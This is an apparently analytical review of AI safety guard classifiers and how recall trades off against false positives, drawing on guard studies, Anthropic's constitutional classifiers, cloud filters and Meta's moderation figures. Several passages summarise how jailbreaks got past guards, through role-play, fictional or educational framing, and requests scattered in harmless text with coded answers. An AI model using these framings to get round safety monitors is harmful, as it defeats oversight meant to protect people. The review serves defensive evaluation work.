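Lin, You and colleagues (2026), in *Reflect-Guard*, fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 prompts, 773 of them harmful, to write a short analysis of a prompt's framing and intent before giving a verdict. The tuned model flagged more prompts on WildGuardTest, which raised recall from 66.3% to 86.3% and lowered precision from 91.9% to 82.1%.

Precision makes the cost look smaller than it was. Combined with the number of prompts of each kind in WildGuardTest, the results imply these error rates:

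| WildGuardTest prompts | Recall, before | Recall, after | FPR, before | FPR, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 86% | 5% | 15% |
| Disguised | 51% | 92% | 7% | 28% |
| Direct | 79% | 82% | 2% | 3% |

(The paper's error analysis gives somewhat different counts for the original guard, which do not fit its main results.)

Nearly all the change, good and bad, was on disguised prompts. Lin and colleagues found that the new false flags were on harmless prompts with fictional framing, role-play or security-related language. Trained on more than three harmful examples for every harmless one, the guard seems to have learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm.

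The written analysis contributed less than the fine-tuning. A version trained on the same prompts with only the verdicts caught 84.5% of the disguised harmful prompts, at a false positive rate of about 17%. With the analysis added, the guard caught about 26 more harmful prompts and flagged about 51 more harmless ones. These are single training runs, and without a full ROC curve for the original guard, it is unclear how much of the gain could have come from lowering that guard's threshold.

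In the remaining misses, the guard's analysis typically described the intent as educational or benign. Four of the five JailbreakBench attacks it missed used elaborate fictional or educational settings. Teaching the guard to name the framing and reason about it made it much less vulnerable to such framing, but the remaining misses were still largely due to it.

### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in where the look-alikes came from, what share of the training data they were, and whether the guard was also trained on harmful examples like those in the test. For the chat models in this table, lower recall means more successful attacks.

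| Experiment | Look-alikes and their share of the training data | Similar harmful examples in training? | Harmful test items | Change in recall, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karne, original requests | OR-Bench, 25% | Very few | Indirect requests | −39 |
| Karne, two-sided ladders | OR-Bench, 25% | Yes | Indirect requests | +3 |
| Karne, two-sided ladders | OR-Bench, 25% | No | Persuasion | −33 |
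| Shire and Kim, DeBERTa | Purpose-written, 1.5% | Yes | Ordinary attacks | −1 at worst |
| Shire and Kim, DeBERTa | Purpose-written, 1.5% | Partly | Attacks in specialist domains | Unknown, perhaps −2 |
| Li and Liu, 1,000 sentences | Written around flagged tokens, about 1% | Partly | PINT and BIPIA | +1 |
| Li and Liu, 2,000 sentences | Written around flagged tokens, about 3% | Partly | PINT and BIPIA | −5 |
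| *WildTeaming at Scale*, chat model | Direct and disguised, about 20% | Yes | Disguised requests | −1.5 |
| Gupta and colleagues, chat models | Disguised, 50% | Yes | Disguised requests | −2 to −6 |

The best explanation for these results is that recall holds up when the training data includes harmful examples similar to those in the test. Karne's experiments come closest to testing this directly, because they all used the same number of OR-Bench prompts. Recall collapsed only when the training data had few or no harmful examples in the style of the test. The ordinary safe examples also changed between experiments, so the comparison isn't perfect.

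The source of the look-alikes matters less for recall. Language models wrote most of them in both the experiments with large losses and those with small ones. Li and Liu's results with 2,000 sentences suggest that the look-alikes' share of the data matters, but it can't be the main reason for the losses. Look-alikes made up half of the data in the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, twice their share in Karne's, yet recall fell far less.

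That recall held up in the injection experiments is only weak evidence that it would hold up in guards against harmful content. A text that discusses prompt injection usually doesn't contain an attempt at one, so the wording tends to determine the label. For harmful content, it often doesn't. The injection guards also had an easier starting point. Before Shire and Kim added any look-alikes, their DeBERTa guard had an AUC of 0.998 on the ordinary test set, whereas Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.70 on Karne's indirect requests. A guard that barely separates harmful from harmless requests is much less able to do without any of the features it relies on.

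The finding about false flags probably carries over better. In both injection studies, look-alikes helped most on text in their own style, and OR-Bench prompts helped Qwen3Guard little on XSTest. Harmless prompts from a service's own traffic might therefore work better than purpose-written ones. Shire and Kim's experiment can't confirm this, because they did not train on prompts from the public collections.

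## What raising the threshold costs

A developer who can't retrain a guard can still raise its threshold. On plain attacks, this can reduce recall only slightly. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa guard caught more than 99% of ordinary prompt injections at a 5% FPR on ordinary harmless text, and 98.4% at a 1% FPR. On indirectly worded harmful requests, raising the threshold reduces recall a lot, and removing the last few false flags usually reduces it the most.

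### Misses at each false-positive budget

Karne varied each guard's threshold so that it flagged from 10% down to 0.1% of the 10,000 benign WildChat prompts. At each setting, Karne counted how many of the 344 requests that Gemma answers only in softer wording got past the guard.

| Guard | 10% FPR | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 39 | 80 | 133 | 177 | 221 | 298 |
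| Qwen3Guard | 85 | 103 | 164 | 245 | 302 | 344 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 108 | 108 | 112 | 162 | 238 | 323 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 272 | 294 | 309 | 321 | 330 | 338 |

(The two loosest thresholds for gpt-oss-safeguard really flagged 7.2% and 4.0%. Its 162 misses at 1% differ from the 153 given earlier, which came from a majority vote over three runs.)

WildGuard missed about one in nine of these harmful requests at a 10% false positive rate, half at 1%, and 87% at 0.1%. Qwen3Guard missed a quarter at 10% and all of them at 0.1%. WildGuard missed the fewest at every setting except 2% and 1%, where gpt-oss-safeguard did better.

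Dividing the extra misses by the FPR saved gives the price of each step.

| Guard | 10% to 5% | 5% to 2% | 2% to 1% | 1% to 0.5% | 0.5% to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 8 | 18 | 44 | 88 | 193 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 | 20 | 81 | 114 | 105 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 0 | 2 | 50 | 152 | 213 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 | 18 | 20 |

Each figure is the number of additional harmful requests missed, out of 344, for each percentage point cut from the FPR. Lowering WildGuard's FPR from 10% to 5% flags 500 fewer of the 10,000 harmless prompts and misses 41 more harmful requests. Lowering it from 0.5% to 0.1% flags only 40 fewer harmless prompts and misses 77 more harmful requests. The theory predicts this steepness at the left end of the ROC curve. Qwen3Guard's figures level off at the lowest FPRs only because it was already catching few harmful requests. Llama Guard 3's figures are low throughout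 for a similar reason, since it caught only 72 harmful requests even at 10% FPR.

The 0.1% column is the least reliable, because ten WildChat prompts determine each threshold. Karne removed conversations that WildChat marks as toxic, but a few harmful prompts left in the data could raise the threshold and make a guard look worse than it is.

A higher threshold also removes proportionally more of the catches that matter most, those of harmful requests the model would answer. At a 10% FPR, the four guards were on average 1.7 times as likely to catch an indirect request that Gemma refused as one it answered. At a 0.1% FPR, the average ratio was 3.5 for three of the guards, and the fourth, Qwen3Guard, caught none of the requests Gemma answered.

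Much cruder guards show the same pattern. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (Meng and Zhang, 2025) tested three keyword lists on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. The longest list caught 22 harmful prompts and flagged 13 safe ones, the middle list caught 18 and flagged 2, and the shortest caught 13 and flagged 1. Switching from the longest list to the middle one removed 11 false flags and added 4 misses, while switching from the middle list to the shortest removed 1 false flag and added 5 misses. With so few prompts, this is only an illustration.

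An over-refusal benchmark can fail to show where to stop. These are Karne's results for the released Qwen3Guard on XSTest's safe prompts and on the 24 external sets of harmful prompts:

| FPR on WildChat | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR on XSTest | 11.2% | 8.0% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Average recall, external sets | 65% | 62% | 53% | 44% | 34% | 5% |

Going from 5% to 2% lowers recall by 9 points and removes most of the false flags on XSTest. At 1%, only one XSTest prompt is still flagged, so raising the threshold further can remove only that one flag there, but it can lower recall by another 39 points.

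Better training reduced the recall lost at strict thresholds, though mainly on text similar to the training data. The version of Qwen3Guard that Karne trained with matched negatives and distillation caught 60% of the held-out indirect requests at a 0.1% FPR, nearly as many as the released guard caught at a 5% FPR. On the external sets, Karne's version had a recall of only 21% at a 0.1% FPR.

### The choice of harmless prompts

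Recall at a 1% FPR can be measured at quite different thresholds, depending on the dataset used to set them. Karne repeated the calibration on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations, using the same filters. The thresholds that flagged 1% of WildChat flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of the LMSYS prompts. Thresholds raised to flag only 1% of LMSYS flagged between 0.2% and 0.5% of WildChat.

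| Guard | Misses, 1% of WildChat flagged | Misses, 1% of LMSYS flagged |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

At a 1% false positive rate, WildGuard misses either half or three-quarters of the 344 requests, depending on which dataset of harmless prompts the developer used to set the threshold. Karne did not test why LMSYS is harder. The scores could be affected by LMSYS having more English prompts (79%, compared with 46% in WildChat) or by the markers that replace personal details in 28% of its prompts.

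The choice of threshold matters even more when harmless prompts resemble attacks. At a threshold of 0.5, Shire and Kim's DeBERTa guard flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless text and 38% of their harmless look-alikes. They tried thresholds from 0 to 1 for two neural guards and a simple word-frequency model. In every training run, no threshold both kept F1 at 0.95 or more on the ordinary test set and flagged at most 10% of the look-alikes from public collections. With F1 held at 0.95, the lowest average FPR on those look-alikes was 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the word-frequency model.

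The threshold had so little effect because most scores were close to 0 or 1. In one run, DeBERTa gave 63% of the look-alikes a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would have changed the outcome for only about 5% of them. This also explains why the thresholds that gave the best F1 in different runs ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 but produced nearly the same results.

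Shire and Kim then chose thresholds using the labels of the look-alikes, which no developer could do for future traffic. This "oracle" gives an upper limit on recall. DistilBERT could reach an FPR of 10%, or even 5%, on all the look-alikes, but its recall on ordinary attacks was then at most 78.9%. That is at least 17 points below the 96.3% it reached at a 1% FPR on ordinary text.

The paper reports a maximum recall of 92.2% for DeBERTa at the 10% target, but that figure doesn't fit its other results. The same passage gives 15.5% as the guard's lowest FPR at any usable recall. With so few false flags on ordinary text, 92.2% recall would also put F1 at about 0.95, so this threshold should have met both targets in the earlier search. Yet the paper reports that the search also failed on the full set of look-alikes. The DistilBERT result is safer to use.

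Two ready-made injection guards in the same study show the tradeoff more directly. Raising the threshold of ProtectAI's guard from 0.002 to 0.5 lowered its FPR on the look-alikes from 32.2% to 21.6% and its recall from 91.3% to 85.8%. Raising the threshold of another guard, DeBERTa-PI, from 0.5 to 0.986 lowered its FPR from 80.4% to 69.4% and its recall from 94.4% to 88.7%. Each guard lost about half a percentage point of recall for each point its FPR fell. That loss is modest, but both FPRs were still far above a tolerable level on this kind of text.

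### Scores that pile up at zero and one

A threshold gives fine control only if the scores are spread out. Suppose a guard gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones. With the threshold at 1, its false positive rate (FPR) is 10%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. The only way to reach a 1% FPR is to flag a random tenth of the items that score 1, which cuts recall from 80% to 8%.

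*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found a loss of about this size in a guard that reads text and images and writes about 238 tokens of reasoning before its verdict. Nearly all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one, and it kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% FPR. The paper contrasts this guard with ResponseGuard, which gives a score without writing any reasoning. But it reports no recall for ResponseGuard at a 1% FPR, so it doesn't show how much ResponseGuard's smoother scores help.

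Na reports only one threshold change for ResponseGuard, a small increase from 0.5 to 0.56. At 0.5, the guard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, along with 28.5% of harmless ones. At 0.56, it interrupted 94.3% of harmful answers, but Na doesn't report the figure for harmless ones.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tracks the harm score as a model reasons. For one harmless prompt, the score rose from 9% to 99% by the end of the reasoning. The average score for harmless items that the models wrongly flagged also rose steadily towards 100%. Some rise was unavoidable in that sample because it included only items with high final scores. Still, it is plausible that a guard's written reasoning largely determines the verdict before the guard gives it, so the score mostly reflects whether the verdict agrees with the reasoning.

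Running such a guard several times and averaging the verdicts would probably add little detail, because when Na had the guard reason about the same text again from scratch, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of cases.

Saturated scores don't always ruin recall, though. gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons before it answers, and its threshold for the 1% budget in Karne's test was within a hundred-millionth of 1. It still missed fewer of the 344 requests at that budget than any other guard, so the tiny differences between its scores must have carried some information about harm. Recording the scores as log-odds, which keep growing as a probability approaches 1, would preserve those differences better, but the guard would still reason differently on each run.

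### Why temperature scaling changes no ranking

Overconfident scores look like a problem that recalibration could fix. Temperature scaling is the usual method. For a guard with two verdicts, the harm score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

where z is the log-odds of "unsafe". Temperature scaling replaces z with z/T, where T is a positive number chosen so that the scores match observed frequencies as well as possible. A T above 1 pulls the scores towards 0.5. But dividing every z by the same positive number leaves the items in the same order, so the ROC curve doesn't change.

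Temperature scaling can change verdicts if the developer keeps the same threshold. With T = 2 and a threshold of 0.9, the guard flags only items whose original logit z was at least 4.39, which is an original score of 0.988. This loses as much recall as raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.988 without scaling. At a threshold of 0.5, scaling changes no verdicts, because z is zero there and stays zero when divided by T.

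Shire and Kim confirmed this on their DeBERTa guard. A temperature of about 2 cut its calibration error from 1.1% to 0.5% but left its FPR on look-alikes unchanged at 38.25%, because they kept the threshold at 0.5, where temperature scaling cannot change which items are flagged. Calibration is still useful for choosing a threshold, because about nine in ten items that score 0.9 are then harmful, at least on traffic like the calibration data.

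Temperature scaling can slightly change the ranking of texts for guards with three verdicts, such as Qwen3Guard, if the developer uses only the probability of "unsafe" as the score. Suppose a guard gives all three verdicts equal probability for one text, so its score is 33% at any temperature (T). For another text, the log-odds of "safe" against "unsafe" are 0.8 and those of "controversial" against "unsafe" are −5. The second text's score is 31% at T = 1 but 39% at T = 2, so it moves from below the first text to above it. However, scaling adds no information about harm that could improve the ranking.

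### Strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which flags controversial text, and a loose mode, which passes it, so together they act as a threshold with only two settings. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers split their training data into two halves. On each half they trained one model to flag readily and another to flag sparingly, by changing the balance of safe and unsafe examples. They then ran both models on the other half and labelled a text controversial when the two disagreed, meaning that it fell between their operating points. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, helped to correct the labels.

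The guard's instructions describe a controversial request as one that "does not explicitly contain prohibited content" but whose intent or context could allow misuse. Many indirectly worded harmful requests fit this description, so loose mode is likely to let them through.

The Qwen report shows precision and recall only in a plot and gives F1 scores elsewhere. If a test set contains only harmful prompts, we can calculate recall from F1, as with WildGuard's HarmBench scores. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a paper on a rival guard from Alibaba, gives scores for both modes on two sets of jailbreak attacks. The figures below are for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard.

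| Harmful prompts | F1, strict | F1, loose | Implied recall, strict | Implied recall, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests (plain requests) | 99.5 | 97.4 | 99% | 95% |
| HarmBench (plain requests) | 100.0 | 98.5 | 100% | 97% |
| S-Eval attacks | 85.9 | 68.5 | 75% | 52% |
| BreakShell attacks | 95.2 | 68.2 | 91% | 52% |

Loose mode lowers recall by 3 or 4 points on plain requests and by 23 to 39 points on attacks. A developer who compared the modes only on plain requests would think that switching barely lowers recall. The attack figures assume that the attack sets contain no harmless prompts. If they contain some, the true recall is a little higher.

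The benefit is also large. On OR-Bench, F1 rose from 10.0 in strict mode to 21.5 in loose mode, which implies that loose mode removed at least about 60% of the false flags. Both scores are low because harmless prompts far outnumber toxic ones in this benchmark.

On test sets with a more even mix, the better mode depends on the annotators' policy. Loose mode raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat and from 68.8 to 81.3 on OpenAI's moderation set. Loose mode can't raise recall, so these gains came from precision. On Aegis, whose annotators marked more borderline prompts as unsafe, it lowered F1 from 91.4 to 76.0. Averages that use the better mode for each set hide the choice between modes.

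The performance drop from loose mode also varies by language. On RTP-LX, a multilingual set of toxic prompts, switching from strict to loose lowered F1 from 92.1 to 74.8 in English, from 91.3 to 53.9 in Japanese and from 88.4 to 43.5 in Arabic. Most of the drop in F1 must come from lost recall, because flagging less rarely lowers precision by much. A developer who tested the switch only in English would badly underestimate its effect on Arabic prompts.

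Switching modes affects F1 less when the guard classifies responses instead of prompts. On six of the seven English response sets in the Qwen report, the modes differed by less than two points of F1. The report suggests that labels vary more across benchmarks for prompts because some benchmarks count borderline prompts as safe, on the assumption that the model will answer them safely. Disguised attacks are a partial exception, since F1 on responses to the S-Eval attacks fell from 72.3 to 62.1.

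Strict mode raises recall by flagging more requests. At the same false positive rate on WildChat, it missed more of Karne's requests than the ordinary score did, so a threshold on the probability of "unsafe" worked better for a developer with a fixed limit on false flags.

### Exemptions written into the policy

It is unknown how much recall a guard loses when its policy exempts fiction, education or professional work. We know of no study that has tested this directly by giving one guard the same harmful requests, framed as fiction or teaching, under the same policy with and without the exemption.

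The closest evidence is a benchmark in *YuFeng-XGuard* that tests guards with instructions to widen or narrow a category of harm. Narrowing a category works like an exemption because it permits text the category used to cover.

| Model | Recall under the changed policy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 95% | 52% |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 89% | 65% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 96% | 64% |
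| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 4% | 50% |

If half the test items were unsafe under the changed policy, gpt-oss-safeguard flagged about 88% of the permitted items and YuFeng-XGuard about 48%. On that assumption, the guards flagged items that an exemption permitted more often than they passed items it didn't cover. Qwen3-8B, a general chat model, instead passed nearly everything, including unsafe items.

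These results don't measure how much recall is lost, because the benchmark combines widened and narrowed categories and its labels follow the changed policy. The categories are also types of harm, whereas an exemption for fiction depends on framing, so a guard could do well on the benchmark and still misapply such an exemption.

Karne's results give limited evidence of how much the policy's wording matters at a fixed FPR. gpt-oss-safeguard missed 153 of the 344 requests with a policy modelled on Llama Guard's categories, and 172 with one modelled on WildGuard's. The difference is small given how much the guard's verdicts vary between runs, and Karne did not design either policy to test exemptions.

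Developers can also avoid a blanket exemption with YuFeng-XGuard, which lets them set a separate threshold for each category of harm. A fiction service could then raise the threshold for violence without raising it for weapons instructions. The paper's prompt tests used a single threshold for all categories, so they don't show how much recall this would preserve.

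## What deployed systems show

Commercial guards have flagged fewer harmless requests since 2025, and in the best-documented case red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack a system) also found fewer serious ways around them. There is much less evidence on how many harmful requests guards miss. Developers tend to report how hard a guard is to break, which differs from recall (the share of harmful requests it flags), and the largest threshold change discussed here took place on social media.

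### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic built these guards to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude writes their training data from a "constitution", a list of rules about what to allow and block. Anthropic challenged outsiders to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one attack strategy that gets detailed answers to every question on a forbidden list. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype without finding one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

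With the version announced in February 2025, refusals on real Claude traffic were 0.38 percentage points higher than with no guard. That is about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to rule out chance. Of 10,000 machine-written attacks, 86% succeeded against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. The guards therefore stopped about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is a measure of recall only for attacks like the ones Anthropic generated.

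Anthropic then let the public attack a guarded model (presumably with the newer guards) for a week. The 339 people who got past the guard on at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons spent about 3,700 hours trying. Four of them got through all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and role-play was among the methods that worked best. Attackers thus beat a guard that flagged less after failing to beat a stricter one, which is consistent with lost recall. The comparison is weak, though, because the questions differed, more people took part, and an automated grader gave them quick feedback on each answer.

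Anthropic's 2026 paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compares four systems. It counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if the attack gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each scoring at least half as high as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Real traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output guards (the 2025 design, rebuilt) | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
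| One guard that reads the whole exchange | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage version | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Final version, with probes | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the result as an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The improvement seems smaller in the paper's table, where the rebuilt 2025 design refused only 0.073% of real traffic. Against that closer baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two versions before it. Even these rates come from different periods and different Claude models.

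The gain in robustness is also less certain than the rates suggest. If the 2025 design and the final system were equally easy to break, their 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems, which all read the whole exchange, gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large from the older design would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. Both calculations treat queries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is, since one person may send many variations of the same attack. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions before testing the last two systems.

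### How both errors could fall together

Raising a threshold can't reduce misses, so reducing both misses and false alarms required better scores. The first change had the guard assess the request and the answer together. Attackers had learned to scatter a request through harmless text and have the model answer in coded language, so that neither the request nor the answer looked dangerous alone. Assessing both gives the guard a better chance of detecting this. Anthropic's existing input guard worked on whole exchanges without special training. With the old and new systems both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, red-teamers found less than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per query in the new system, which cost 50% more to run.

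The second change cut that cost by using a guard that needs little compute to screen all traffic and escalate suspicious exchanges to a stronger guard. A false flag at the first stage wastes only computing time, so the developer can set that stage's threshold low. In the final system, the first stage escalates about 5.5% of traffic and the system refuses 0.05%, so roughly 109 of every 110 escalated exchanges still go through. But the stronger guard checks only escalated exchanges, so the whole system's recall can't exceed the first stage's.

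The third change was to add a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the chat model's own activations at almost no cost. The probe does the first screening, and for escalated exchanges the final score is

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(guard),

where each z is a score on the log-odds scale. Averaging helps if the two make different mistakes. In an invented example with the threshold at 2, the guard gives an attack a score of 0.5 and the probe gives it 4. The guard alone would miss it, but the average is about 2.4, so the system flags it. A harmless request gets 3 from the guard and −1 from the probe. The guard alone would flag it, but the average is 0.8, so the system passes it.

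Anthropic found some evidence for this explanation. The probe and an external guard agreed less than two external guards did about which jailbreak attempts looked worst, and combining the probe with a guard worked better than combining two guards. Karne saw no gain from pairing monitors, but that test flagged a request whenever either monitor did, so the monitors' false flags added up instead of averaging out.

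The refusal rate is also low partly because it is a share of all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. It therefore doesn't show how often the system blocks a chemistry student's questions. Anthropic reports that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external guards did, even when all of them were set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but it doesn't give the rates.

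### Why red-team hours are not recall

One vulnerability in 198,000 queries is a poor measure of the guard's recall, because red-teamers also send half-finished attempts and harmless tests, and the chat model refuses some requests without any guard. An attack that gets answers to only five of the eight questions is not counted, even though the guard has missed harmful requests. Hours of red-teaming are even less informative about recall, because they measure how long people take to find an attack, and once someone has found one, the guard may miss it every time.

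The result also depends on who tests the system. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Different measures can also give different results. Red-teamers found vulnerabilities in the two-stage system at the same rate per query as in the single exchange guard, but took less time on average to find each one.

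*Constitutional Classifiers++* includes one test that comes closer to measuring a miss rate. Anthropic ran its guards on about 7,000 red-team exchanges from people whose attacks it had never used in training, with each guard set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe, and fewer succeeded against the probe combined with an external guard. If many of the 7,000 exchanges never contained a harmful answer, the miss rate on those that did would be higher. Anthropic also chose the weights for the combination using the same exchanges it tested it on. It didn't run the test on the guards from before the refusal rate came down, so the results don't measure how much recall was lost in the reduction.

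### Fewer flags in biology and cybersecurity

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with guards that blocked almost every biology question, because it judged the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The system passes flagged requests to a less capable Claude model, so a false flag inconveniences the user less than a refusal would.

Anthropic has since both tightened and loosened its guards. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a stricter cybersecurity guard after Amazon researchers got the model to find software vulnerabilities despite the existing one. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and *Made with Fable 5.1* later announced cuts in flagging. In between, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described a stricter approach to cybersecurity.

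| Change | Effect on flags | Evidence on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, cybersecurity, June 2026 | More flags on routine coding, no figure | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, July 2026 | May cause friction for harmless users | Blocks roughly ten times more "potentially harmful activity" than for earlier models |
| Anthropic, biology, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology requests diverted | Guard "would still generally trigger" |
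| Anthropic, cybersecurity, Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer interventions per coding session | No critical-severity jailbreak found |

None of Anthropic's three announcements gives recall before and after the change. The 99% figure covers a single technique that Anthropic trained the new guard to block, so it doesn't measure recall on anything else. OpenAI's tenfold figure counts blocked activity, some of which may be harmless, so by itself it doesn't show how much recall improved.

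For the biology change, Anthropic rewrote the guard's constitution to exempt harmless uses, such as everyday health questions and learning about biology, and retrained the guard on new data. The earlier guard blocked nearly all biology, so it already caught nearly every harmful request that was recognisably about biology. Recall could hardly have risen, and the important question is how far it fell. The announcement reports no test on harmful requests framed as educational, which are the obvious case to check. Anthropic still diverts professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design, which should limit what anyone can gain by posing as a researcher.

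The 60% cut in cybersecurity flags is partly a change of policy. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, so the guard passes some requests that it used to block on purpose, but Anthropic describes the whole reduction as a cut in false positives. In the jailbreak testing, "critical" is the highest of five levels on Anthropic's draft scale, so the result does not rule out less severe failures.

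Anthropic says its cybersecurity guards block a large fraction of low-risk requests so that fewer high-risk ones get through. It says that whether penetration testing and similar work is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. A guard can't distinguish legitimate requests from harmful ones when the text is identical, so Anthropic blocks this work for general users and offers more permissive guards to people it has vetted.

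OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI tested the chat model without its guards, so the result doesn't measure guard recall, but it does mean that a harmful request the guards miss is less likely to get a harmful answer.

### Three cloud platforms compared

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, an outside test, reports both missed harmful requests and wrongly flagged harmless ones for the built-in filters of three large, unnamed cloud platforms. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that sells protection for AI systems and so has an interest in showing gaps. It finished the tests before 10 March 2025 and used each filter's strictest setting, with the same chat model behind all three.

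The harmful prompts were 123 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench that had worked before. The 1,000 harmless prompts were mostly ordinary questions, mathematics, code reviews and image descriptions, with a few that contained alarming words.

| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged at input | 0.1% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Jailbreak prompts flagged at input | 53% | 91% | 92% |
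| Role-play among the misses Unit 42 classified | 42 of 51 | 10 of 11 | 7 of 9 |
| Harmful answers caught at output | 9 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

(Platform 1 flagged 65 of the 123 jailbreaks, which leaves 58 misses, but Unit 42 lists only 51.)

Platform 2 flagged half a percentage point more of the harmless prompts than Platform 1 and caught 38 percentage points more of the jailbreaks. Platform 3 flagged more than twenty times as many harmless prompts as Platform 2 and caught two more jailbreaks. These results resemble the steep start and flat end of a ROC curve, but they come from three different guards, so they don't show how much recall any one platform would lose by raising its threshold. Most of Platform 3's false flags were on mathematics questions, which suggests a fault that its developer could fix without losing recall.

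Most of the harmful prompts that each platform missed used role-play. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 123 prompts used role-play, so recall on them can only be bounded. Platform 1 missed 42 role-play prompts, so there were at least that many. At least nine of the 123 were not role-play, so Platform 1 caught at most 63% of those that were. Platform 2 missed 10 and so caught at least 76%, and Platform 3 caught at least 83%. Harmful role-play can therefore be caught, at least when it comes from a public collection that developers may have trained on. Unit 42 reports no false-positive rate for harmless role-play, so Platforms 2 and 3 may have flagged most role-play, harmful or not.

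The test of the output filters ran with the input filters off. The chat model stopped 109 of the 123 attacks, which left 14 harmful answers for each filter to catch. Platform 3, which had the strictest input filter, missed 6 of them, the most of any platform. Most of the missed answers came from prompts that gave the model a persona, and several also used a story or a respectable purpose such as teaching or preventing crime. With only 14 answers per platform, the ranking could easily change in another test, but the results show that a platform can be strict about requests and still miss harmful answers.

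### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that Meta's filters would need much higher confidence before removing a post. He called this a tradeoff and said "we're going to catch less bad stuff" (Zuckerberg, 2025).

Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), US mistakes had fallen by half by the end of March. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%.

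A company that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its accuracy stays the same. By the third quarter, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), precision was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram. If the mistaken share of removals went from 15% to 10%, which fits these estimates, mistakes would fall by only a third. To fall by 75%, removals themselves would have to drop by more than half. (This is rough, because the count of mistakes covers the United States and the precision figures cover the world.)

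EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and those for bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million. Even if 20% of the earlier bullying removals were mistakes, about 6.3 million were correct, which is 1.2 million more than the later total. So unless people posted less bullying or Meta's error rate was unusually high for bullying, the company removed over a million fewer posts that broke its rules.

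Prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to rule-breaking content, stayed about the same for most kinds of harm. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Prevalence of violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing, and work to reduce mistakes |
| Q2 2025 | Higher, no figure | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
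| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and labelling |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

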